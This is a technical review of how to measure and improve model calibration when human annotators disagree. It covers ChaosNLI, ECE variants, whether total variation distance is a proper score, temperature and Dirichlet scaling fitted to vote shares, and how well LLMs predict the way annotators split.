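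They tested this on ChaosNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Annotators read a premise and a statement, then decide whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per item, and its creators picked items on which no more than three of five earlier annotators had agreed. One premise describes an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom. For the statement that she is sewing, 35 annotators chose definitely correct, 34 definitely incorrect and 31 neither.

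Baan and colleagues propose three measures in place of ECE. Here *f*(*x*) denotes the model's probabilities for item *x*, and π(*x*) denotes the share of annotators who chose each label. *H* is entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one label and largest when the labels are equally likely.

$$\text{EntCE}(x) = H(f(x)) - H(\pi(x))$$
$$\text{RankCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i)\text{ and }\pi(x_i)\text{ rank the labels in the same order}\bigr]$$
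$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |f_k(x)-\pi_k(x)|$$

EntCE compares the model's uncertainty with the annotators' disagreement, RankCS compares how the two order the labels, and DistCE compares the probabilities themselves. DistCE uses the total variation distance, which with two labels is the gap between the predicted probability of a label and the share of annotators who chose it. DistCE is the strictest of the three. For example, if the model gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the annotators' shares are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, EntCE is zero even though the model ranks the labels in reverse order, while DistCE is 0.6.

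The table compares RoBERTa, a 2019 language model fine-tuned for this task, with an "oracle" that outputs each label's exact share of the 100 votes. The EntCE row gives mean absolute values.

| Measure | RoBERTa | After temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
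| Mean EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Mean DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three, 0.25. That number equals one minus the average share of the majority label, so it measures only how divided the annotators were.

Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but only slightly reduced its distance from the annotators' label shares (DistCE). It improved some of the worst predictions but worsened some that had been nearly perfect, and on average the model went from too certain to too uncertain. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature, 2.0, to minimize ECE on the test items, so the ECE of 0.03 is a best case. A temperature chosen to match the annotators' shares might have brought DistCE below 0.22.

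To find a realistic target, they also built two "human" classifiers, each from a random 20 of the 100 votes on each item. RoBERTa made far more large errors than either, with or without temperature scaling. The comparison slightly favors the human classifiers, because the 100 votes used to score them include their own 20.

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, applied the same test to text generation. About 40 people had guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in English passages. When the most popular guess counted as correct, a predictor built from half of the human answers had an ECE of 0.57. ChatGPT, asked for a list of 40 possible words, had an ECE of 0.08, yet its average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.82, the worst of any system tested. The ChatGPT version was from 2023 or earlier, but the flaw is in measuring ECE against the most popular guess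 and doesn't depend on the version. In medicine, *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) similarly argues that forcing expert opinions into a single label biases evaluation against models that express uncertainty.

The argument is right about the oracle, but its conclusion is too broad. ECE against the majority label is a sensible measure of whether a model's confidence matches the probability that most annotators would choose a label. The oracle scores badly because it reports the share of annotators who chose the label instead. The measure may well suit a company that has to predict a dataset's official label, but a good score isn't evidence that the model can estimate how much people disagree.

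### ECE against a random annotator

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, accept the criticism of majority labels but keep ECE. They draw one annotator's label at random for each item, compute ECE against those labels, and average over 100 repetitions. The result measures the overconfidence that users would notice if they checked each answer with one randomly chosen person. Baan and colleagues' oracle passes this test, because when it gives a label 0.7, 70% of annotators agree with that label. ECE therefore remains usable once the majority label, which caused the problem, is no longer the target.

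An artificial example shows how much the choice of target matters. Tao and colleagues generated points in three clusters. Two had undisputed labels, while annotators split 70 to 30 over every point in the middle one. The researchers trained a small neural network on the majority labels, then fitted a temperature to the same kind of labels. The fitted temperature of 0.62 raised the network's confidence, which lowered ECE against the majority from 0.033 to 0.011 but raised ECE against random annotators from 0.063 to 0.096. If the clusters are equally large, full confidence in the middle one adds 0.30/3 = 0.10 to ECE against random annotators, which accounts for essentially all of the final 0.096.

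On ChaosNLI, temperature scaling with majority labels reduced RoBERTa-Large's ECE against random annotators from 0.278 to 0.106. Fitting the same single parameter to the share of annotators who chose each label reduced it to 0.032, which supports the view that the problem was using majority labels as the target.

Drawing labels at random adds some noise to the ECE. With 100 items in one bin and a true agreement rate of 70%, the observed rate differs from 70% by 3.6 percentage points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE of about 0.036. Tao and colleagues tested on about 1,550 ChaosNLI items. If these were spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of roughly 0.03, about the same as their best methods. Replacing accuracy in each bin with the average share of annotators who agree with the model avoids this noise, because no labels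 are drawn.

### What calibration over groups misses

ECE averages over all answers with similar confidence, whichever labels it uses. Suppose half of the 100 comments split 85 to 15 and the other half 55 to 45. A model that gives 70% confidence every time has an ECE of zero against random annotators, but its confidence is off by 15 points on every comment. A moderator couldn't use it to choose the most disputed comments for a second review.

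Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, use a known decomposition of squared error that puts a number on this. Let *c* be the model's confidence in an item, π the share of annotators who agree with the answer, and *a* the average of π over all items with the same confidence. The expected Brier score against a random annotator is

$$\underbrace{E[(c-a)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{E[(\pi-a)^2]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{E[\pi(1-\pi)]}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

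For the model that always predicts 70%, the three terms are 0, 0.0225 and 0.1875, which add up to 0.21. No model can reduce the disagreement term, but one that distinguished the two kinds of comment would remove the grouping term, which ECE does not measure.

The difference is large in real data. Tao and colleagues' two ChaosNLI models had ECEs of 0.106 and 0.116 against random annotators after temperature scaling with majority labels. But on single items, the average gap between confidence and the share of people who agreed was 19 to 25 points, depending on how divided the annotators were. The difference is even larger in Ilia and Aziz's results for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Its ECE was only 0.02 when they scored it against the word the passage's author actually wrote, which is much like asking one random person, but its average distance from the human distribution was 0.64.

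Matching the whole distribution on each item avoids this weakness, provided that the distance measure rewards a model for getting the distribution right.

### Is total variation distance a proper score?

Baan and colleagues list as an advantage of DistCE that it is a proper scoring rule. It is not, and the simplest case shows why. Suppose an item has one annotator, who chose label *y*. The observed share is then 1 for *y* and 0 for every other label, so

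$$\text{DistCE} = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl[(1-f_y) + \sum_{k\neq y} f_k\Bigr] = 1-f_y.$$

The expected value of this score over the annotators who might have labelled the item is 1 − Σπₖ*f*ₖ, where πₖ is the share of annotators who would choose label k and *f*ₖ is the probability the model gives it. Lower is better, and because the expression is linear in the model's probabilities, a model does best by putting all its probability on the most likely label. On a comment that splits people 70 to 30, a forecast that matches the split has an expected score of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% for the majority label scores 0.30. Absolute error has the same flaw on right-or-wrong questions.

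Adding annotators weakens this incentive but does not remove it. With two labels, the model minimizes its expected distance by reporting the median of the share that the annotators will produce, whereas an honest report is the mean. If five annotators each have a 70% chance of saying "hateful", the median share is 80% and the mean is 70%. The table gives the expected scores of three forecasts for such a comment.

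| Annotators | Distance: says 70% | Says 80% | Says 100% | Squared error: says 70% | Says 80% | Says 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.380 | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.173 | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.042 | 0.052 | 0.132 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.092 |

The problem is worst for minority opinions. If fewer than about 13% of people would call a comment hateful, probably none of five annotators will, and the model gets the best expected score by predicting no disagreement. With the 100 votes of ChaosNLI, the prediction with the best expected score is always within a percentage point of the true proportion, so the problem doesn't affect Baan and colleagues' own results. It matters for people who use DistCE on datasets with three or five annotators, which are far more common.

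Statisticians had already worked out the general theory. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) also deals with comparing a predicted distribution with a limited number of observations. It defines a distance as *k*-proper if, with *k* observations, no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Distances derived from proper scoring rules are *k*-proper for every *k*, but several popular distances built on absolute differences are proper only in the limit of many observations. One of these, the area between two cumulative distributions, tends to reward forecasts that are too narrow. With two labels coded 0 and 1, this area equals the total variation distance, |*p* − *q*|, where *p* and *q* are the two distributions' probabilities for the label coded 1. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and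 Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), which Baan and colleagues cite in its published version, shows that a symmetric distance between two probabilities can come from a proper scoring rule only if it is a linear function of (*p* − *q*)², which rules out |*p* − *q*|.

Squared distance has no such problem. Let π̂ be the share observed among *n* annotators. For each label,

$$E[(f-\hat\pi)^2] = (f-\pi)^2 + \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{n}.$$

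The model's report affects only (*f* − π)², so the model does best by reporting its honest estimate for every *n*, as the right half of the table shows.

The log score, −Σπ̂ₖ ln *f*ₖ, is also proper, and its expected value doesn't depend on *n* at all. For the 70–30 comment it is 0.611 for the honest forecast and 0.639 for a forecast of 80%. But it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a label that somebody chose. This is a practical nuisance with language models, which may well state 0% when asked for a distribution in words. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) rejects the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the distance that belongs to the log score, partly for this reason and uses total variation instead. The Brier score would have avoided both problems. (Anyone who does use the divergence should weight it by the annotators' shares, Σπ̂ₖ ln(π̂ₖ/*f*ₖ).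 The formula that Thorarinsdottir and colleagues print weights it by the forecast, which does not match the log score.)

### How few annotators distort the scores

A proper score still contains noise when the panel is small. With five annotators on the 70–30 comment, a perfect model has an expected squared error of 0.042 and an expected total variation distance of 0.173, entirely because of sampling noise in the panel.

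For squared distance, Mimori and colleagues correct the average over items exactly by subtracting π̂(1 − π̂)/(*n* − 1) for each label. This requires at least two annotators per item, because one annotator's label gives no information about disagreement. They tested the correction on artificial items whose true probabilities were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. By the formula above, a perfect predictor's uncorrected squared error on these items would average 0.083 with two annotators, the same as the true squared error of a program that always predicts 50%. Even with two annotators, the correction brought the perfect predictor's score close to its true value of zero. A corrected score for one item can be negative, so only the average is meaningful.

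Total variation distance has no equally simple correction, but researchers can estimate its noise by splitting the human answers to a prompt in half and comparing the halves. In Ilia and Aziz's data, the halves had about 20 answers each and were 0.42 apart, so much of GPT-2's distance of 0.64 from the human answers is probably sampling noise.

Small panels don't systematically bias ECE when it is measured against random annotators' labels. One label per item is enough, as long as the annotator is a random member of the relevant population. The majority rule does worst because the meaning of its label changes with panel size, so collecting more labels can raise the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model. If a model correctly predicts that 70% of annotators would choose a label, its ECE is zero with one annotator per comment, because the majority label is then a random annotator's label. With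 five annotators, the minority wins the vote on 16% of the comments and the ECE is 0.14. It rises to 0.22 with eleven annotators and 0.30 with a hundred.

Tao and colleagues found, oddly, that using more human labels per image increased the error of temperature scaling with majority labels, measured against random annotators. They used small photographs with about 51 labels each and varied how many of those labels they included. The error probably rose because a vote among a few people sometimes goes to the minority, so the resulting labels still show some of the disagreement, while a vote among 51 people hides nearly all of it.

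### When disagreement is error

So far the annotators' distribution has been the truth that a model should match. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, take the opposite view, in which each item has one true label and annotators sometimes get it wrong. Suppose an annotator wrongly says "hateful" for a share α of harmless comments and rightly says it for a share β of hateful ones. Among comments with the same confidence,

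$$\text{share labelled hateful} = \alpha + (\beta-\alpha)\times\text{share truly hateful}.$$

Solving for the last term gives the outcome needed to measure calibration. If α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and the annotator labels 70% of a bin hateful, then (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 75% of the bin is truly hateful. Hanada and Futami's corrected ECE applies this adjustment to each annotator's labels, averages the results, and compares the average with confidence.

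If annotators never flag harmless comments but miss 30% of hateful ones, all 100 of the 70–30 comments are hateful. A confidence of 0.7 is then 0.30 too low, which matches the result under the majority rule but not under the random-annotator rule, where 0.7 is calibrated.

When annotators are wrong, matching their labels can make a model's probabilities less accurate. Hanada and Futami took predictions of people's income from census data, simulated annotators who made errors, and recalibrated the predictions by averaging labels within bins. Using the raw annotator labels raised ECE against the original labels from 0.066 to 0.092, while using corrected labels lowered it to 0.008. They also used photographs that three people had each classified, and reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles. Fitting a model to the average response lowered its ECE against the responses from 0.028 to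 0.005 but raised its ECE against the reference labels. The reference labels are clearly the better target here, since almost everyone would agree that calling a truck an animal is a mistake.

The correction depends on two strong assumptions, that annotators err independently and that each annotator's error rates are the same for all comments with the same true label, whatever the model's confidence in them. A comment with a slur that only some communities recognize violates both, because it is harder to label than other hateful comments and the same kinds of people will miss it. Researchers also need at least three annotators to estimate the error rates, or two if the model's scores divide the comments into groups with different shares of true positives.

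Estimating the error rates doesn't test whether there is one true label. Three annotators choosing between two labels can produce eight patterns of votes, which have seven independent frequencies. The model also has seven parameters: the share of true positives and two error rates for each annotator. It can therefore fit a wide range of data exactly, including votes that differ only because the annotators hold different opinions. With four annotators there are fifteen independent frequencies and nine parameters, so the model can fit badly, and a good fit is some evidence for it.

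### Telling error from real disagreement

Asking many more people gives some evidence of whether annotators are making errors or hold different opinions. If every comment has one true label and error rates are constant, the share of annotators who say "hateful" should settle near β for hateful comments and near α for the rest, with few comments in between. Real differences of opinion can produce any share. ChaosNLI's near three-way split over the woman at the loom is hard to reconcile with constant error rates, since all 100 people agreed on other items in the same dataset. The item could still have one true label that is very hard to see, but nobody has explained what that label would be.

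The same dataset also contains evidence of error. Its items were included because no more than three of the five original annotators agreed on them, yet some items received 100 identical votes when they were annotated again. For one of these, annotators had to judge whether a man is running, given that a man running a marathon is talking to his friend. The original disagreement on that item almost certainly came from carelessness or different instructions.

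Asking the same people again separates the two explanations more directly. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what annotators believe the right label to be from how consistently they express that belief. Suppose 70% of annotators label a comment "hateful". If they all hold firm opinions, they will all repeat their first answer. If each instead answers "hateful" at random with probability 0.7, only 58% will give the same answer twice. No score computed from a single round of votes can distinguish these cases, because the votes look the same in both. Repetition can't reveal that someone misunderstood the instructions, however, because they will make the same mistake again.

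If the same annotators keep dissenting on the same kind of comment, independent mistakes are unlikely to explain it. Demographic data can reveal some of these patterns, but finding no demographic pattern proves little, because individual differences don't reduce to group membership, a point that *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) takes from earlier work on annotation.

Whether disagreement can indicate an error also depends on the instructions. When a project asks annotators for their own opinion, a dissenting label can hardly be wrong. Other projects provide a rubric, which makes the idea of an error more meaningful because there is an intended answer. Bisharat and colleagues' annotators had a rubric with examples, and the researchers conclude that the remaining disagreement comes from the subjectivity of the task and not from vague instructions. That doesn't follow,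 because people can also misapply a clear rubric. Having experts apply the rubric to a sample of the disputed comments would show how much of the disagreement comes from such mistakes.

Disagreement in most datasets is probably part signal and part noise. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not classify it as either in advance, which seems right when nobody has collected repeated or expert labels. A researcher without such labels can report calibration against randomly chosen annotators and state that it measures agreement with people.

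Some labels that annotators disagree about can be checked against an outside fact. A biopsy, for example, can usually show whether a skin lesion is malignant. Tao and colleagues also tested their methods on photographs of skin lesions, but they treated disagreement among simulated dermatologists about the diagnosis as part of the truth to match. If 70% of dermatologists would call a lesion malignant and 95% of lesions with that level of agreement turn out to be cancer, a model that reports a 70% chance of malignancy is well calibrated to the dermatologists but understates the risk by 25 percentage points.

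## Fitting models to human disagreement

No objective test can settle whether a joke is offensive. When the goal is agreement with people, a model's confidence should match the share of people who would choose its label. The easiest way to achieve this is to rescale a trained model's probabilities, but rescaling is usually fitted to the majority label, which produces confidence that doesn't match that share.

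### Why majority labels give too low a temperature

In Tao and colleagues' three-cluster experiment, calibrating on majority labels raised ECE against random annotators to 9.64% with temperature scaling, 9.70% with Platt scaling, and 9.65% with histogram binning, which gives every answer in a bin the same corrected confidence. The problem therefore isn't specific to temperature scaling.

The loss function explains it. Suppose a share *q* of annotators chose the majority label for a comment, and let *z* be the log-odds that the model gives that label. The two possible targets lead to different losses:

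$$\text{majority label:}\quad -\ln\sigma(z/T)$$
$$\text{annotators' shares:}\quad -q\ln\sigma(z/T)-(1-q)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(z/T)\bigr)$$

When the model gives the majority label a probability above 0.5, the majority loss keeps falling as *T* shrinks, so every such comment pushes the fitted temperature down, however divided the annotators were. The loss on shares is lowest when the scaled probability σ(*z*/*T*) equals the annotator share *q*. If a model gives 0.9 to a label that 70% of annotators chose, this happens at *T* = 2.6.

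When a temperature is fitted to majority labels, comments on which the model favours the wrong label raise it, because confident errors add heavily to the loss, while comments the model gets right lower it. The fitted temperature can therefore exceed 1 and still be too low to match the annotators' disagreement. For an image classifier tested on photographs with about 51 human labels each, fitting to majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03, and fitting to the annotators' shares gave 3.18.

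### Calibrators fitted to votes

The simplest fix is to keep the single temperature but fit it to the shares of annotators who chose each label. One label per item from a randomly chosen annotator is enough, because the expected loss on such labels equals the loss on the shares. On the photographs, fitting to one label per image gave an average temperature of 3.17, compared with 3.18 using all the labels.

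Dirichlet scaling is more flexible. It takes the model's raw scores for all the labels, a vector **z**, and computes

$$\hat{\mathbf c} = \text{softmax}(W\mathbf z + \mathbf b),$$

where the softmax converts scores to probabilities and the developer fits the matrix *W* and the vector **b** to the annotators' shares. With three labels this makes 12 parameters. They can correct a habit such as giving "neither" too little probability, which a temperature can't.

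Many datasets publish only the majority label. For these, Tao and colleagues construct a target that puts 1 − ε on the majority label and spreads ε evenly over all the labels, including the majority label. They set ε to one minus the average probability that the model gives the majority label, then fit a temperature to this target.

The table shows how these methods did on ChaosNLI, the inference dataset with 100 votes per item. Each cell gives ECE against random annotators, then the log score. Lower is better for both.

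| Method | Target | RoBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.278 / 1.384 | 0.360 / 2.148 |
| Temperature | Majority label | 0.106 / 0.886 | 0.116 / 0.900 |
| Dirichlet | Majority label | 0.116 / 0.889 | 0.127 / 0.895 |
| Temperature | Smoothed majority label | 0.042 / 0.873 | 0.027 / 0.881 |
| Temperature | Annotators' shares | 0.032 / 0.862 | 0.035 / 0.877 |
| Temperature | One random label per item | 0.028 / 0.862 | 0.032 / 0.877 |
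| Dirichlet | Annotators' shares | 0.026 / 0.839 | 0.032 / 0.836 |

Changing the target helped far more than adding parameters. ECE can't rank the last few rows, since even a perfectly calibrated model would get about 0.03 on a test of this size. Tao and colleagues suggest that fitting to one random label worked better than fitting to the full shares because the randomness discourages overfitting. Chance is a simpler explanation, especially for a method with one parameter, which has little room to overfit. The methods differ more clearly on the log score, where Dirichlet scaling does best.

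Relying on ECE can be misleading. Isotonic regression on the shares also gave RoBERTa-Large an ECE of about 0.026, but its Brier score was 0.549, worse than the 0.537 from a temperature fitted to majority labels. Isotonic regression adjusts only the top label's probability and gives many different items the same value.

The smoothed target did surprisingly well given that it contains no information about annotators, but this may be partly luck. A model that was always right and always certain would produce an ε of zero, however much people disagreed. On ChaosNLI, Baan and colleagues' RoBERTa disagreed with the majority on 26% of items, and the average minority share was 25%. If Tao and colleagues' models were similar, their error rate would have brought ε close to the right value. But for one skin-lesion model, the method set the temperature at 3.98 when 2.68 would have fit the annotators'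 shares, and ECE fell only from 0.170 to 0.155.

For the two skin-lesion datasets, Tao and colleagues simulated nine dermatologists per image in ISIC 2019 and five in DermaMNIST. They based the simulated votes on a table of how often doctors confuse one diagnosis with another. The disagreement therefore depends only on the diagnosis, so a textbook melanoma divides the simulated doctors as much as a borderline one. The other two datasets, the photographs and ChaosNLI, have real votes. On these, Dirichlet scaling fitted to vote shares reduced ECE by 71–84% compared with a temperature fitted to majority labels, so the main result doesn't depend on the simulations.

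### Training on votes instead of majority labels

Temperature scaling gives a disputed comment and an obvious one the same probabilities if the model's raw scores for them are the same. A model can learn which items people dispute only if its training data includes the disagreement.

Softer targets might help only because they make a model less certain. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* by fine-tuning a small DeBERTa model on 2,179 ChaosNLI items with one of three targets: the majority label, the share of the 100 annotators who chose each label, or, as a control, the majority label with uniform smoothing, which moves a fixed fraction of the probability to all labels equally and needs no extra annotation. The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the annotators' shares on 467 test items, overall and for each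 third of the items when sorted by disagreement. The last column is the correlation between the entropy of the model's probabilities and that of the annotators' votes.

| Training target | All items | Least disputed | Middle | Most disputed | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.226 | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 | 0.487 |
| 30% smoothing | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
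| 50% smoothing | 0.201 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 | 0.446 |
| Annotators' shares | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 | 0.643 |

Smoothing brought the model closer to the annotators on average, but none of the five strengths tested helped it tell disputed items from clear ones. Heavy smoothing did best on the most disputed third of items, where the votes were spread out, but did worse on the items where nearly everyone agreed. Temperature scaling afterwards didn't close the gap either; the best smoothed model reached an entropy correlation of 0.494.

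The Brier score results are similar. Smoothing at 30% cut the reliability term from 0.033 to 0.012 but left resolution at about 0.16, while training on shares improved reliability to 0.005 and resolution to 0.171. Kohli equates resolution with sorting items by ambiguity, but resolution is also higher when a model correctly predicts the most popular label, which is why the model trained on majority labels already scored 0.160. The entropy correlation is better evidence that a model sorts items by ambiguity. Training on shares also did better on this measure in a stricter test, in which Kohli trained on 80 of the annotators and evaluated on the other 20. The correlation was 0.577 for shares and at most 0.417 for smoothing.

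Kohli tested how many annotators the training needs by repeating it with random subsets of the votes and measuring how much of the gain from 100 annotators remained.

| Annotators per item | Gain in divergence | Gain in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Tao and colleagues needed only one label per item because they used thousands of items to fit a single temperature. A model that has to learn what makes an item contentious learns much less from one vote per item. But Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer who can afford 20,000 votes should buy ten votes on each of 2,000 items or one vote on each of 20,000. The model also benefited from all 100 annotators' votes on the validation items, which determined when training stopped.

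Most datasets have only three to five annotators per item. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, trained RoBERTa-Large on hate speech labels from one to five annotators per comment. Training on votes slightly improved ECE and the Brier score, but the model still gave high confidence to most disputed comments. This may be partly because they made the targets by applying a softmax to the vote counts. With two labels, the result depends only on the winning margin, so a 3–2 split, a 2–1 split and a single vote all give the winning label a target of 0.73. The target therefore doesn't distinguish disagreement among annotators from a single annotator's vote.

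The natural target for ratings is the whole distribution, because an average of 3 on a five-point scale can mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* reports that training on the distribution of ratings, instead of their average or yes-or-no labels, produced better calibrated models that had similar or better accuracy and needed much less post-hoc calibration.

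### What large language models know about disagreement

A large language model's training text includes many arguments, so the model might predict how people would split without training on their votes, but its token probabilities are a poor guide to that split. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3 on texts that can have several labels at once, such as a tweet that is both angry and sad. The 8-billion-parameter base model often gave its top emotion a probability of about 40%, while the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model usually gave its top emotion nearly 100%.

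These spikes can occur even when the model goes on to choose other labels. It writes its labels one after another, each with a probability near 100%, and the second label often had almost no probability when the model wrote the first. The probabilities at the first step therefore indicate which label comes first, not how many people would choose each. Each label's highest probability across all the steps is a better estimate of that. On Reddit comments with seven groups of emotions, the distance from the annotators' shares, summed over the seven, was 1.27 with this method and 4.71 with one based on the first step alone. A fine-tuned BERT, a far smaller model, got 0.63. Further training generally made the Llama models better at choosing labels but worsened their log scores, because they were more certain when wrong.

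Sampling does only moderately well. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* collected 40 answers per comment from four models, at four sampling temperatures, for 2,000 comments from the same Reddit collection with its full set of 28 labels. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance from 0 to 1, was between 0.45 and 0.59, against 0.30 for a RoBERTa model trained on the dataset. The models were also poor at telling which comments people would dispute:

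| Model | Divergence from annotators | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.299 | 0.471 |

The divergences probably overstate the problem. Each comment had only three to five annotators, and the researchers deliberately oversampled comments on which no two annotators shared a label, which made up a quarter of the sample but only 6% of the dataset. For those comments, the "human distribution" is mostly noise. However, RoBERTa's predictions were much closer to the human distributions despite the same noise.

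Post-hoc calibration helped a little. Temperature scaling reduced the divergence by only 1–4%, because it can't correct a bias toward the wrong label, and three of the models chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points too often. Fitting an isotonic regression for each emotion reduced the divergence by 12–14% for those three but increased it for Qwen3-8B. The models did best on emotions with obvious vocabulary. Across comments, their rates for gratitude correlated with the human rates at 0.59–0.76, while their rates for approval correlated at only 0.10–0.15.

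The remaining option is to ask the model for the distribution directly. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared this with sampling on five yes-or-no tasks, which covered hate speech, which of two chatbot replies is more helpful, and whether a comment expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. One prompt asked what percentage of annotators would say yes. Another asked for the most likely human label, and the researchers counted the answers over ten samples. The stated percentages were closer to the human shares in 92.5% of 120 matched comparisons, but sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label.

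That comparison isn't quite fair. A model that believes 70% of people would call a comment hateful should answer "hateful" all ten times when the prompt asks for the most likely label. The result does show that repeated answers to such a prompt are a bad measure of disagreement, but we can't tell from it how sampling would do if each prompt asked the model to answer as one randomly chosen annotator.

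### Chat models and reasoning models

Ni and colleagues also asked whether reasoning helps. They compared chat models, which were trained on human preferences, with reasoning models built on the same base models. DeepSeek-R1, the largest reasoning model, was trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The four smaller reasoning models were trained on R1's outputs. The table gives the average gap between stated and actual shares, first for 1,000 random items and then for 200 on which at least a third of annotators dissented.

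| Task | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | Chat model, direct answer | Chat model, step by step | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.272 / 0.109 | 0.254 / 0.272 | 0.250 / 0.202 | 0.247 / 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.115 / 0.256 | 0.229 / 0.233 | 0.203 / 0.207 | 0.177 / 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.178 / 0.166 | 0.249 / 0.294 | 0.226 / 0.237 | 0.215 / 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.168 / 0.191 | 0.265 / 0.279 | 0.246 / 0.217 | 0.242 / 0.261 |
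| Ambiguous emotion | 0.186 / 0.153 | 0.273 / 0.223 | 0.252 / 0.193 | 0.257 / 0.246 |

Asking a chat model to think step by step improved its predictions on both sets. But Ni and colleagues conclude that training models to reason makes them worse at predicting disagreement. On the disputed items, reasoning models did better in only 18% of matched comparisons. In a sample of 40 items, the reasoning models mostly applied the annotation guidelines as if everyone would read them the same way, whereas chat models took people's different backgrounds into account.

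The evidence for harm is weaker than it looks, because the disputed set contains only items already known to be divisive. A program that always answered 50% would be off by at most 17 points on these items, less than the average error of every language model in the table, so scoring on this set mainly rewards hedging. On the random items, where hedging on everything increases error, reasoning models came closer to the human shares in 62% of comparisons. They seem to give more extreme percentages, which improves accuracy when people agree but reduces it when they don't.

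The models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but size alone may not solve the problem. Ni and colleagues compared models from 8 to 671 billion parameters and found that larger models improved more consistently at predicting the majority label than at predicting the split on disputed items.

Training on disagreement helps more. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, taught two 8-billion-parameter models to give a label, a short rationale and a confidence between 0.5 and 1, with the share of annotators behind the label as the target for the confidence. A second stage used reinforcement learning. It rewarded rationales that identified reasons for disagreement, and it rewarded confidence by one minus the distance from the annotators' shares. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy against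 the majority label followed by the average distance from the shares:

| Training | Sarcasm | Sentiment | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.485 / 0.423 | 0.769 / 0.235 | 0.675 / 0.269 |
| Majority labels | 0.844 / 0.216 | 0.826 / 0.246 | 0.817 / 0.196 |
| Labels, rationales and confidence | 0.840 / 0.158 | 0.824 / 0.156 | 0.804 / 0.173 |
| Both stages of the full method | 0.856 / 0.146 | 0.838 / 0.147 | 0.836 / 0.160 |

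Some of the drop in distance comes from more accurate labels, since a confident wrong label is far from the annotators' shares. But accuracy explains little of the drop between the second and third rows, where it hardly changed while the distance fell on all three tasks. On sentiment, training on majority labels had made the model more accurate but moved it slightly further from the annotators.

The reward uses Lu and colleagues' distance, which for two labels is the total variation distance. It can favour overconfident forecasts when there are few annotators, and these datasets have between three and six. The test measure is the same distance, so readers can't detect the resulting overconfidence from the published results. Using squared distance for both the reward and the test measure would fix both problems.

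The skill also transfers only partly between tasks. After the full training on sarcasm, the model's distance on offensiveness was 0.228, lower than the 0.269 it had without training but much higher than the 0.160 it reached when trained on offensiveness.

### Whose disagreement?

The share of annotators who choose a label depends on which group the annotators are drawn from. Suppose a dataset draws its annotators equally from two communities, and that 90% of the first and 50% of the second would call each of a set of comments hateful. A model that gives each of these comments a 70% probability of being labeled hateful has an ECE of zero against randomly drawn annotators, but its confidence is 20 points too low for the first community and 20 points too high for the second. If 80% of the next batch of annotators come from the first community, the pooled share rises to 82%, even though neither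 community's opinions have changed.

Calibration within groups, or multicalibration, requires confidence to match the outcome separately for each group *g*:

$$P(y=1 \mid c=p,\ g=k)=p \quad\text{for every } p \text{ and every group } k.$$

In the example, a single number per comment cannot meet this requirement, so the model has to take the group as an input and give 90% for one group and 50% for the other.

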